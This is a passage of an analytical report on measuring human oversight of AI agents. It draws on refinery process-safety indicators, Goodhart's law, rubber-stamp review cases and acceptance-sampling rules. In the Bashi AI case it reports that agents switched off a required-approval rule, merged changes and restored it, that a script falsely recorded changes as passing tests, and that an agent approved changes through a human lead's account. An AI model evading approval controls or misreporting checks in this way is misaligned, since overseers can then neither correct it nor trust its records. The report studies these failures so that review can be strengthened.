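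Most of the discoveries came from one-off searches of old records, so the lags partly reflect when each company decided to look. If Anthropic had started its July review three months earlier, it could have found the January incident after about three months, or found none of the later ones. The incidents also happened during training and testing, so they are evidence of how quickly developers notice what their agents do on other people's systems, but only weak evidence of how quickly anyone discovers a reviewer's mistake in ordinary delegated work.

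## Leading and lagging indicators in process safety

The AI incidents of 2026 are too few to show whether developers are getting better at overseeing their agents. Explosions at refineries and chemical plants are also too rare to show whether safety is improving. A plant can run for decades without one while its safeguards decay, so a clean record is weak evidence that the plant is safe. Over the past 20 years, these industries have developed ways to measure the safeguards.

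Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. It is distinct from personal safety, which concerns falls, vehicle accidents and other injuries to individual workers. The industry learned why this distinction matters from an accident at a refinery with an excellent injury record.

### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower without letting any out. The tower's gauge showed the level falling while the tower overfilled, and a separate high-level alarm didn't go off. Liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which caught fire and exploded. The blast killed 15 people in and around nearby office trailers and injured 180.

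*Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) reports that the refinery's recordable injury rate before the accident was a third of the industry average. The rate improved so much in 2004 that BP paid the whole workforce an extra bonus, although three workers died that year, two of them in a process accident.

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency, investigated the explosion. CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes the trends that the injury rate had hidden:

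- Leaks and other unplanned releases rose by 52%, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.
- The refinery closed 79% of its process safety action items in 2004, down from 95% in 2002 and below its target of 90%. The process safety manager said the figure had fallen since BP stopped using it to calculate bonuses.
- In the five years before the explosion, liquid rose above the range of the tower's gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups. Operators didn't report this, and managers didn't look at the computer records that showed it.
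- The same vent system had already had eight incidents. Three appeared in no BP database, and staff investigated only two as safety incidents.

Managers also had direct warnings. The refinery's 2005 safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, said the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". BP's executives had considered intervening at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved.

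Texas City already stood out before its explosion, ranking 79th of 82 US refineries in 2004 for the share of time its equipment was available to run. Still, warnings are easier to pick out after an accident, and other refineries may have had worrying figures without exploding.

At the CSB's urging, BP set up an independent panel under former US secretary of state James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), or Baker panel, found serious process safety weaknesses at all five of BP's US refineries. It concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates as an indication of acceptable process safety performance" (quoted by Izundu in the *Oil & Gas Journal*) and recommended that BP develop both leading and lagging indicators for process safety. The federal workplace safety regulator had made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections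 on sites with high injury rates.

Injury rates are a misleading measure of process safety because most injuries come from hazards, such as ladders and vehicles, that have little to do with the chemical process. Hopkins points out that nobody in the airline business would judge flight safety by how often staff are injured at work. An AI company would make the same mistake if it treated a low rate of offensive chatbot replies as evidence that its staff check agents' research properly.

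### Pairing leading and lagging measures

In the UK, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, had already worked with the chemical industry on better measures after accidents at BP's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland. The resulting guide, HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), also known as HSG254, tells companies to pair a leading indicator with a lagging one for each critical control. HSE calls this "dual assurance". Once a company has put someone in charge, the method works like this:

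1. List the accidents that could happen and their immediate causes, such as a hose wearing out or a tank overfilling.
2. For each cause, identify the controls that should prevent it, and state what success looks like, for example "no leaks from worn equipment".
3. Choose a lagging indicator that counts the times a control failed to achieve this.
4. Choose one or two leading indicators that check whether the critical parts of the control are working as intended.
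5. Set a tolerance for each leading indicator, meaning the point at which senior managers step in. Managers set it, not the people who do the work.
6. Investigate every failure and every breach of a tolerance, and review the indicators every few years.

The guide includes a worked example of a chemical storage site with 160 tanks. For the inspection and maintenance system, the lagging indicator is the number of unexpected leaks from failed hoses, pumps, pipes and tanks. The leading indicators are the share of safety-critical equipment that performs to specification when tested and the share of repairs finished on time.

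HSE rejected the share of inspections done on schedule, a popular measure, because test results are closer to the outcome the company wants. It also rejected a count of fires caused by faulty electrical equipment, because such fires should be so rare that counting them would be of little use.

A mismatch between paired leading and lagging indicators can help diagnose a problem. If the leading indicators are on target but the leaks continue, the control probably doesn't work. If the leading indicators look bad but nothing leaks, the company is probably measuring something too far removed from the critical control.

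### Why plants count small events

The American Petroleum Institute (API) published its own standard, *Recommended Practice 754*, in 2010 and a third edition in 2021. The standard sorts indicators into four tiers. The table shows roughly where events at Texas City, which predate the standard, would fit.

| Tier | What it counts | Example from Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with greater consequences | The 2005 explosion |
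| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | Some of the smaller leaks among the 607 in 2004 |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Start-ups in which liquid rose above the gauge's range |
| 4 | Lapses in operating discipline and management | Closing 79% of action items instead of 90% |

The lower tiers are useful because minor events tend to happen before serious ones, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2016). If minor events become more frequent, a serious one may be on its way. *Near-misses predict future incidents* (2026), from the institute's process safety centre, CCPS, gives examples of near misses such as workers using an out-of-date operating procedure, an instrument that is out of calibration and a pallet of raw materials left on the dock for days. None of these hurts anyone, but each shows that part of the safety system isn't working.

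This reasoning applies only when the minor events could develop into the serious one, so it covers overfilling a tower, which can lead to an explosion, but not twisting an ankle. The accident pyramid is a diagram with many minor accidents at the base and a few major ones at the top. Hopkins cites the safety researcher Andrew Hale, who argued that many people misread it as showing that minor accidents of any kind lead to major ones.

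API intends companies to report the top two tiers publicly, using standard definitions, and to keep the lower two for internal use at each site. Outsiders can therefore compare how often companies have releases, but not the condition of their safeguards. The three trade unions on the committee that developed the standard withdrew in August 2009, according to slides that Keim presented for API, so no union represented workers when the committee finished.

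### Whether leading indicators predict accidents

Several studies have tested whether employees' opinions of safety at their site predict leaks and fires. *Leading and lagging* (Payne et al., 2010) matched a survey of 7,728 employees at 62 sites with records of process incidents from the year before and the year after. Opinions about routine housekeeping were related to environmental incidents in both years, so past incidents may have partly shaped those opinions. Opinions about maintenance backlogs and how promptly the site corrected problems were also related to releases and fires.

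*Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) surveyed 2,188 people in an oil and gas company and found that offshore installations with poorer safety climate scores had more leaks over the next 12 months, but it covered only 28 installations. Aalberg, Kvalheim and colleagues did a larger study, with 49,500 responses to eight surveys between 2001 and 2015, and found only "some support" for the idea that such scores predict leaks and spills. Payne, Véchot and Ashraf (2023) add, in *Extending the empirical evidence for process safety climate*, that earlier research had mostly measured attitudes to safety in general, with more emphasis on personal safety.

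Leading indicators therefore seem to predict leaks to some extent. These studies don't show that the indicators predict disasters, which are too rare for this kind of test. The evidence about disasters comes mainly from investigations like the one at Texas City, where the investigators already knew what had happened.

Hopkins's criticism of the whole debate also centers on rarity. He argues that an indicator is useful if the events it counts happen often enough to give a meaningful rate, whether people call it leading or lagging. If a plant averages one major accident every 20 years and its safeguards deteriorate until the risk doubles, it still has about a 61% chance of going five years without an accident, compared with 78% before. Leaks give a much clearer signal. If they happen independently, chance alone would usually move a yearly count of 399 by only about 20 in either direction, so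 a rise to 607 almost certainly reflects a real change.

Hopkins also shows that both the Baker panel and HSE use the terms inconsistently. For a plant's safety alarms, the company can measure how many tests it does on schedule, how many alarms fail those tests, and how many fail when workers need them. HSE's definition makes failed tests a leading indicator, but one of its examples counts them together with failures in use as a lagging indicator.

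He considers failures in use the best measure of safety, as long as they happen often enough to count. Otherwise a company should measure earlier events in the chain, going back only as far as it has to. If a dangerous coal-mining industry doubled its safety audits but just as many miners died, nobody should say that safety had improved. A company can also easily improve a measure of activity by doing the activity badly. *Why a near miss is never a leading indicator* similarly argues that a near miss is already a failure of some barrier, and that companies undervalue lagging indicators.

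### Transferring the method to AI oversight

HSE says its method can also work for other organisations that need a high level of assurance that their systems are working as intended. Several researchers want AI companies to learn from safety-critical industries, though for somewhat different reasons:

- *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that these industries have refined risk management for decades, while AI developers have adopted little of it despite warnings of severe harm. It calls for board-level oversight and an audit function that is free from peer pressure. BP's board had no member responsible for checking the company's programmes to prevent major accidents.
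- Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applies a method for working out how a complex system can become unsafe. He notes that AI companies don't describe in detail any structured way of identifying hazards.
- *Engineering a safer world* (2026) argues that even sudden disasters follow a build-up of weaknesses across many systems, and compares these weaknesses to health indicators.

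Suppose a company's agents write changes to its payment software, and the accident it most wants to prevent is a fault that misdirects customers' money for months. People review each change, automatic checks then run before release, and experts audit a random sample of released changes. Hopkins's three measures of an alarm system can be applied to each of these controls:

| Control | Is it happening as intended? | Does it work when tested? | Has it failed in use? |
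|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Share of payment changes that someone other than the author reviewed | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Faults found after a reviewer approved the change |
| Automatic checks | Share of changes that went through every check | Share of planted errors that the checks block | Faults that passed the checks and reached customers |
| Deep audits | Share of audits that are overdue | Share of known faulty changes that auditors recognise | Faults that customers or staff find in changes the auditors passed |

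The first two columns would usually count as leading indicators and the last as lagging. A company that followed HSE's advice to keep only a few indicators would probably choose the planted-error result over the share of changes reviewed, because a reviewer can approve a change without reading it. Similarly, staff at Texas City ticked off critical steps in the start-up procedure that nobody had carried out.

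The company should still track overdue audits, since it can't learn from an audit that hasn't happened. If audits are overdue because the auditors are short of time, managers need to add auditors. Pressing the existing ones to finish on schedule would probably make each audit less thorough.

A fault that a reviewer approves and an automatic check then stops is a near miss. No customer loses money, but the human review has failed. Suppose reviewers approve 20 faulty changes in a quarter and the checks stop 19 of them. If the reviewers then get worse and approve 40, the checks might stop 38. The number of faults reaching customers would rise only from one to two, which could easily be chance, while near misses would double from 19 to 38. Busy AI teams have an advantage over refineries because they produce so much work that near misses may be common enough to count every few weeks.

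Under API's tiers, escaped faults would belong in Tier 1 or Tier 2, depending on how much harm they did. Near misses would belong in Tier 3, and skipped reviews and overdue audits in Tier 4.

Tolerances need care when the numbers are small. A tolerance of zero makes sense for unreviewed payment changes, because even one should be investigated. But if the company plants four errors a month and its reviewers catch 70% on average, they will catch two or fewer in about one month in three. Managers who stepped in each time would soon stop taking the warning seriously, so they should judge the detection rate over a longer period.

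### Where the analogy breaks down

HSE's method starts from a list of things that can go wrong, and its guide assumes that the company already has a safety management system. Refineries have had many decades to learn how tanks and pipes fail, much longer than AI developers have had with their systems. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, describes machine learning as an immature industry whose first safety frameworks were about two years old. AI systems also change within months, so reviewing the indicators every few years would be far too slow. A company would need to reconsider its planted errors and tolerances with each major new model.

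Layers of protection also offer less safety if they miss the same faults. If three checks each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, only one fault in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three rely on the same AI model and it can't recognise 5% of faults, at least one in 20 gets through, about 50 times as many. Safeguards in plants can also fail together, as the tower's gauge and high-level alarm did at Texas City. But engineers can add a device that works on a different physical principle, while an AI reviewer from another company may have learned from much of the same data.

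Many AI faults leave no physical sign, and this is the hardest difference from process safety to overcome. Leaking fuel smells and can set off a gas detector, but a wrong analysis can look just like a correct one. This undermines Hopkins's preference for counting failures in use, because the count also falls when people stop looking for failures.

It also makes HSE's advice on mismatched indicators risky. Suppose reviewers' detection rate on planted errors falls from 70% to 50%, but the number of known escaped faults stays the same. HSE's guide would suggest that the planted errors are a poor test of review. But it is at least as likely that more faults are escaping and nobody has found them yet. The company should run a random audit before discarding the test.

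## What happens to review figures when they become targets

Managers who track oversight figures usually want to act on them, for example by requiring people to review a minimum share of AI work. But once pay, promotion or permission to release a product depends on a figure, people have a reason to improve it, and they can often do so without checking the work any better, sometimes even while checking it worse.

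### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it to control something. The social scientist Donald Campbell similarly observed that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to track. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, cites the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later paraphrase of Goodhart, that a measure loses its value once people start aiming for it.

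Much of the evidence comes from public services. In the 1960s, some US police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes they solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint, or by waiting to record it until they had solved the crime. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found that burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to more burglaries, probably including some they hadn't committed. Staff at US employment offices did quick, ineffective interviews when they were rated by the number of interviews, and concentrated on the easiest cases when they were rated by the number of people they placed in jobs. In 2001 the UK's National Audit Office found that nine hospital trusts, under government targets for waiting times, had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records.

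Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish several ways in which a measure can fail. For oversight, the distinction matters when it changes the remedy:

- Some figures only correlate with good checking. Careful reviewers may write more comments, but requiring comments doesn't make anyone careful. The remedy is to measure something closer to checking itself, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.
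- Some figures are informative only within a certain range. A ten-minute review is probably better than a ten-second one, but a two-hour review may be no better than a one-hour review. The remedy is to set a minimum instead of rewarding every increase.
- People may game a figure deliberately. The remedy is to make the measurement hard to predict or have someone else collect it.

### Approvals without reading

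Review coverage is probably the easiest figure to inflate, because an approval counts whether or not the reviewer read the change. In Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026), a study of 77,949 merged pull requests from 261 public projects, 62% of approvals contained no words. The study left out trivial changes and work by bots. In the 41 projects with enough data for 2019, 2022 and 2026, the share of approvals without words fell by 0.8 percentage points between the first two years, then rose by 8.4 points by 2026.

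Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes people on code changes, so it benefits if readers think review is failing. Silent approvals were common before coding agents. Voss, a software blogger, describes a 2024 study of five large projects in which people approved 64.7% of pull requests without a review comment. The 62% is therefore weak evidence of an effect of AI, though the rise within the same projects is somewhat better. A silent reviewer may have read the change carefully or discussed it elsewhere, but 509 approvals came faster than anyone could have read the code.

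Reviewers may also feel more comfortable approving agents' work than they should. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* cites a January 2026 study in which agents' code was more redundant than human code, yet reviewers felt better about approving it.

A team can even reach 100% coverage without knowing whether a person made the decisions. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) describes such a case at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. While preparing for an outside audit of its controls, the team set GitHub to block any change to the main version of its code unless someone other than the author had approved it and the tests had passed. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 changes, excluding those from an automatic updating tool, met both conditions. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an AI agent using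 the account of Manji, the technical lead.

GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by Manji. In some cases the agent was passing on Manji's decision, and in others Manji had left the decision to the agent. Nobody recorded which were which, so the 71 can't be read as a count of approvals Manji didn't decide on.

Approvals from people can also mean less than they seem to. One of Manji's engineers approved two agent-built changes on condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub counted these as full approvals, and the team merged both changes without the fix.

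### Insurance denials signed in about a second

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, used software on some claims to flag tests and treatments that didn't match the diagnoses for which it accepted them. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

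Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, whereas ten minutes per claim would have taken 50,000 hours. Review coverage was 100% on paper, since a doctor had signed every denial. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months.

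Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. A former Cigna executive who led the system's development told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases. According to The Hospitalist, two Cigna members later sued in California, arguing that the company had not conducted the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require.

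Appeals would have been a poor check on the system, because Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal. Suppose a tenth of the 300,000 denials were wrong. If 5% of those 30,000 patients appealed and all of them won, Cigna would record 1,500 mistakes, an error rate of 0.5% instead of 10%. Appeals could also be slow. One patient had to take his case to an outside reviewer, who ruled in his favour seven months after his $350 blood test.

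### How the other figures can improve while checking gets worse

Cigna's 1.2-second figure was informative partly because Cigna tracked speed, so nobody had a reason to make reviews look longer. If a regulator required five minutes per claim, doctors could leave a file open on an idle screen. A minimum can also become the norm. Manheim cites a limit on flight crews' working hours that led airlines to schedule crews as close to it as possible. A five-minute minimum could shorten reviews that used to take twenty.

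Even when reviewers really do spend more time, they don't necessarily check better. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs but caught fewer of the faulty ones.

Reviewers can raise the number of errors they find by reporting trivial ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis by Haider and Zimmermann of 19,450 comments on agents' code, in which reviewers often raised documentation and style as well as whether the code worked. Comments on documentation and style can be useful, but they are quicker to write than an explanation of a subtle fault. A reviewer who used to find 24 errors a month, 12 of them serious, might start reporting 60, only 6 of them serious. A bonus for each error found could also tempt a team to let its agents leave easy mistakes for reviewers to catch.

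Evaluator agreement rises when reviewers copy the AI or each other. *The Pulse*, a software newsletter from The Pragmatic Engineer, relays anecdotes of developers who simply approve a change if the AI review has no real comments. In the earlier example, two independent reviewers each caught 60% of errors and together caught 84%, with a kappa of 0.28. If the second reviewer copies the first on half of the outputs, kappa rises to 0.64, but together they catch only 72% of errors.

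Incident counts fall when people stop reporting incidents, as the police figures did when officers left complaints unrecorded. An employee who expects to be blamed for reporting an AI mistake may fix it quietly instead. The company's record then looks better, but the company learns less about its agents.

### Who takes the blame when sign-off is a formality

Regulators and companies often treat a signature as evidence that a person made a judgement. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it hard to comply with state law.

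Software companies also rely on sign-off for accountability. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* says that the merge button, from its introduction in 2008, required another developer's approval, and argues that developers will always make the final decision. But Manji notes that GitHub's AI reviewer can now submit approvals that count towards the number a project requires.

A person who signs off on work without being able to check it may still take the blame when something goes wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

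One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the plane into a stall and didn't recover. Two of the three had mostly flown aircraft that pilots monitor more than they fly. US news coverage focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts.

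In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had misclassified her, and its self-driving mode had switched off the car's built-in safety features. Soon after, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

Reviewers of AI work can be in a similar position. Their names are on the approvals, but managers set their workload and the time they have for each item. Elish's argument, however, concerns public blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the press reported the accidents, and the operators largely escaped blame.

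A reviewer who had enough time, information and authority to reject a change but didn't read it bears some responsibility. An organisation can make that responsibility easier to judge by recording each reviewer's workload alongside their approvals. If someone had to approve 400 changes in a day, the record would be evidence that managers had made careful review impossible.

### Remedies and their costs

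A second figure that is harder to improve in the same way can expose gaming:

| Figure | Pair it with | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Review coverage | Share of planted errors caught | Coverage rises but the share caught falls |
| Review time | Faults that random audits find in accepted work | Reviews get longer but faults don't fall |
| Errors found | Number of serious errors found | The total rises but serious errors don't |
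| Evaluator agreement | Accuracy on items with known answers | Agreement rises but accuracy doesn't |
| Incident count | Share of incidents that outsiders noticed first | The count falls but the outsiders' share rises |

The paired figures take more work to collect, and people may learn to game them too. Manheim warns that adding measures doesn't help if the same trick improves all of them. For example, reviewers who recognise planted errors could score well on both coverage and detection without reading anything else.

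Random audits are harder to game because the reviewed team can't predict which outputs the auditors will choose, but they are better at measuring a whole team than at catching one careless reviewer. Suppose someone approves 100 changes without reading them, 5 of the changes are faulty, and auditors examine 2% of accepted work. The chance that they examine any of the faulty changes is less than 10%. Asking the reviewer to explain the audited changes would make the carelessness easier to detect, since there is an 87% chance that the auditors examine at least one of the 100. But this would take up reviewers' time as well as the auditors'.

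Keeping some measures out of performance reviews gives people less reason to distort them. England's phonics check for young schoolchildren was introduced to find those at risk of struggling with reading. Manheim reports that it became a way to grade teachers and schools, and that it added almost nothing useful to teachers' existing assessments. But if measures are kept out of performance reviews, managers can't use them to deal with a reviewer who is clearly careless. Airports accept the risk of distortion and require security officers with low hit rates to retrain, which is reasonable because officers can't easily raise their hit rate without finding more fake threats.

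Organisations can also keep a measure secret or change it regularly. Manheim argues that secrecy prevents gaming for a while, but people work out the measure from who gets rewarded, and they may think the system is unfair. Changing measures makes trends harder to see. A company could rotate the figures it uses to judge teams while tracking one other measure throughout, with no consequences for anyone.

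Collecting review figures independently matters most when the people or agents under review can change the records or the rules. At Bashi AI, agents used accounts that could switch off the approval requirement, and they switched it off several times before October. In one case a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change and restored the rule ten seconds later. Another script wrongly recorded four changes as having passed their tests.

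Manji found the gaps by using GitHub's records to recalculate whether each merged change had an earlier approval and a passing test for the exact version merged. This took about a thousand automatic queries for 786 changes, so an outsider with access could repeat it with little effort. This method couldn't show who had made each decision, so Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from accounts that no agent can use. Outside collectors would also need access to private records, and they might misread figures that the team would understand.

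### When a gameable figure is better than none

An imperfect figure can still improve oversight. Before Bashi AI enforced its rule, 127 of 391 changes (32%) had an approval from someone other than the author. Under the rule, 192 of the 263 changes to the main version (73%) had an approval from an engineer's account, even counting as unapproved the 71 that rested on an agent's approval through Manji's account. One of the two engineers relied on AI agents to help with reviews and didn't read every line, but the rule probably still brought more human attention to the code.

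How useful such a figure is depends partly on how far people can push it. A simple model treats the measured score as the sum of two parts:

M = G + ξ

Here G is how well someone checks and ξ is everything else that affects the score. Suppose the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A reviewer who scores 20 points above average is then, on average, 10 points better than average at checking. The difference in scores is larger than the difference in skill, but choosing the highest scorers still tends to pick better checkers.

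This can fail when ξ takes extreme values much more often than G does. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that, among the top scores, a higher score can then go with worse performance. Approvals per day could easily behave this way. One reviewer might read twice as fast as another, but someone who doesn't read can approve hundreds of times as many changes. Review coverage can't go above 100%, which limits how misleading it can be, but a reviewer can still reach 100% without reading anything.

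Bad results are often more reliable than good ones, because people usually game a figure to look better. If a team's records show that it reviewed 20% of its agents' changes, it probably has a problem, unless it reviews work somewhere the records don't cover. If the records show 100%, someone still needs to test whether the reviews find errors. A figure that people can game is therefore still useful for spotting problems, as long as managers don't treat a good result as proof that there are none.

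A review figure can be worse than no figure if a good result leads an organisation to drop its other checks. Manji expects an auditor to read the 71 approvals as the technical lead's own, and recommends that companies tell auditors when agents submit approvals. Without that disclosure, an auditor could accept all 263 changes as independently approved and have no reason to look further.

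## Telling earned trust from eroding oversight

Measures of human review can fall even when nobody manipulates them. People sensibly check less when AI work becomes more reliable, but they also check less when they are tired, busy or used to approving things. In both cases approvals get faster, comments get rarer and agents run longer without interruption, so an organisation that sees only these changes can't tell whether its trust in the AI is justified or its oversight is failing.

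### The case for trust

Expert attention is scarce, and checking everything wastes it. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives an extreme example from the Second World War. Testing every bullet in advance would have left the military with none to ship, but bullets might have failed in battle if it had tested none.

Reviewing outputs takes time that reviewers could spend elsewhere. Suppose they catch 60% of the errors in the work they check. If 5% of outputs are faulty, they find about one error in every 33 reviews. If better models cut the faulty share to 0.5%, reviewers find about one in every 333 and could probably prevent more harm by checking something else.

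People also rely on a lot of work they never read. Hardly anyone reads the machine instructions that a compiler produces from a programmer's code. But compilers earned this trust over decades, and they normally turn the same code into the same instructions every time, so one user's bug report helps everyone. A language model, however, can get the same task right one day and wrong the next.

There is also some evidence that relying on AI hasn't made code worse. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) compared open-source projects before and after they adopted AI and found no evidence of a broad decline in quality. Issues, which include bug reports, fell from 29.6% to 19.2% of newly opened items. But average monthly changes to source code also fell, from 13.4 to 4.7, so there was less new code in which to find problems. After allowing for trends over time, the study found no reliable change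 in the number of issues opened.

### The case for erosion

People may also check less for reasons unrelated to the error rate. Approving is easier than reading, a growing workload leaves less time for each item, and people who stop doing the work may lose the skill to judge it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve many commands stop paying close attention to them.

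Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has evidence of eroding oversight from a trial with paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Better AI can't explain this drop, because the researchers planted the commands. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to approve requests from the start.

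Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. They may sensibly be giving plans more attention, because a plan affects everything Claude does next. But users can reject a plan without finding a mistake in it, so the higher rate could also reflect how often they change their minds about what they want.

### Anthropic's figures on how people supervise agents

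Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with its models. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic staff fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that staff are giving Claude more autonomy and getting better results.

This is probably at least partly right, because Anthropic released stronger models during those months. But Claude judged success here too, so mistakes that users didn't notice may count as successes. If the only change had been that staff paid less attention, interventions would have fallen and recorded successes could have risen. Random audits of sessions from both months could tell the two explanations apart.

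The study also compares new and experienced users of Claude Code:

- New users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, users do so more than 40% of the time.
- People with around 10 sessions interrupt Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users do so in about 9%. A turn is the work Claude does between starting and its next stop.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in people's strategy, from approving every step to watching for problems. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures less favorably, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

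The rise in interruptions is the study's best evidence that trust was earned, because people who had stopped paying attention would probably interrupt less. But many interruptions aren't corrections. In 32% of cases, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks, which need more human input.

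Experienced users may also let Claude do more in each turn. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, a prompt from an expert in the task typically set off 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice. If experienced users resemble these experts, they interrupt about 0.75 times per 100 actions, while new users interrupt about once.

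The longest 0.1% of agent turns also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and early January 2026, although the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth even when new models came out, so Anthropic argues that better models can't be the only cause. It suggests that experienced users were building trust, but growing carelessness would also produce a smooth increase.

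Among businesses that build on Anthropic's models, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. The lower figure does not necessarily mean that organisations are careless with complex tasks, because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Complexity is also a poor guide to stakes, since a one-line edit can break a payment system. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude estimated them and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

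The expertise study is similarly ambiguous. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. This could mean that Claude made fewer mistakes or that people noticed fewer of them. It could also mean that people had started using Claude Code for other things, since writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20% of sessions.

The results for experts are somewhat more reassuring. Their sessions ended in success, with evidence such as passing tests or saved code, about twice as often as novices' sessions. The people who delegate most per instruction therefore seem to be the best able to judge the result. But Anthropic couldn't observe whether anyone later used the work, and users can save faulty code.

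Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI report human interventions as a measure of how well agents perform, not as evidence that people inspected or understood the work. They recommend using changes in such measures to decide where to investigate.

### How manufacturers earn lighter inspection

Manufacturers have long had to decide when a good record justifies less checking. In acceptance sampling, an inspector examines a random sample from each batch of goods and accepts or rejects the whole batch on the result. Switching rules then make inspection stricter or lighter depending on recent results. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) sets out these rules:

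| Change in inspection | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail |
| Tightened to normal | Five batches in a row pass |
| Tightened to stopped | Five batches fail during tightened inspection, and inspection resumes only after the producer has fixed the problem |
| Normal to reduced | At least ten batches in a row pass with few defects, production is steady, and lighter inspection is desirable |
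| Reduced to normal | One batch fails, production becomes irregular, or other conditions call for it |

The rules are designed so that a producer needs at least ten good batches to earn reduced inspection but can lose it after one bad batch. The international standard, ISO 2859-1, is similar but awards points for good results. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives 30 points as the threshold for reduced inspection.

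Skip-lot sampling goes further and lets some batches through without inspection. *Skip-Lot Sampling* (1990) credits the idea to Harold Dodge in 1955. The new edition of the ISO standard *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) adds rules for switching to it. Under the usual plan, SkSP-2, inspectors check every batch until *i* in a row have passed. They then check each batch with probability *f* and return to checking every batch as soon as one fails.

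Suppose a team's agents produce 1,000 changes a week, and auditors examine 50 of them at random. The week's batch passes if no more than two of the 50 are faulty, and otherwise the team re-reviews all of it. After six passes in a row, the auditors check each batch with a probability of one in five. If an inspected batch passes with probability P, the share of batches they check in the long run is:

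share of batches checked = f / (f + (1 − f) × Pⁱ)

| Faulty changes | Chance that an inspected batch passes | Share of batches checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 21% |
| 2% | 92% | 29% |
| 3% | 81% | 47% |
| 5% | 54% | 91% |

The rule leads auditors to check about a fifth of the batches when the agents are reliable and almost all of them when they aren't, even if the auditors don't know the true fault rate. By contrast, when people gradually stop reading, nothing makes them start again after a failure.

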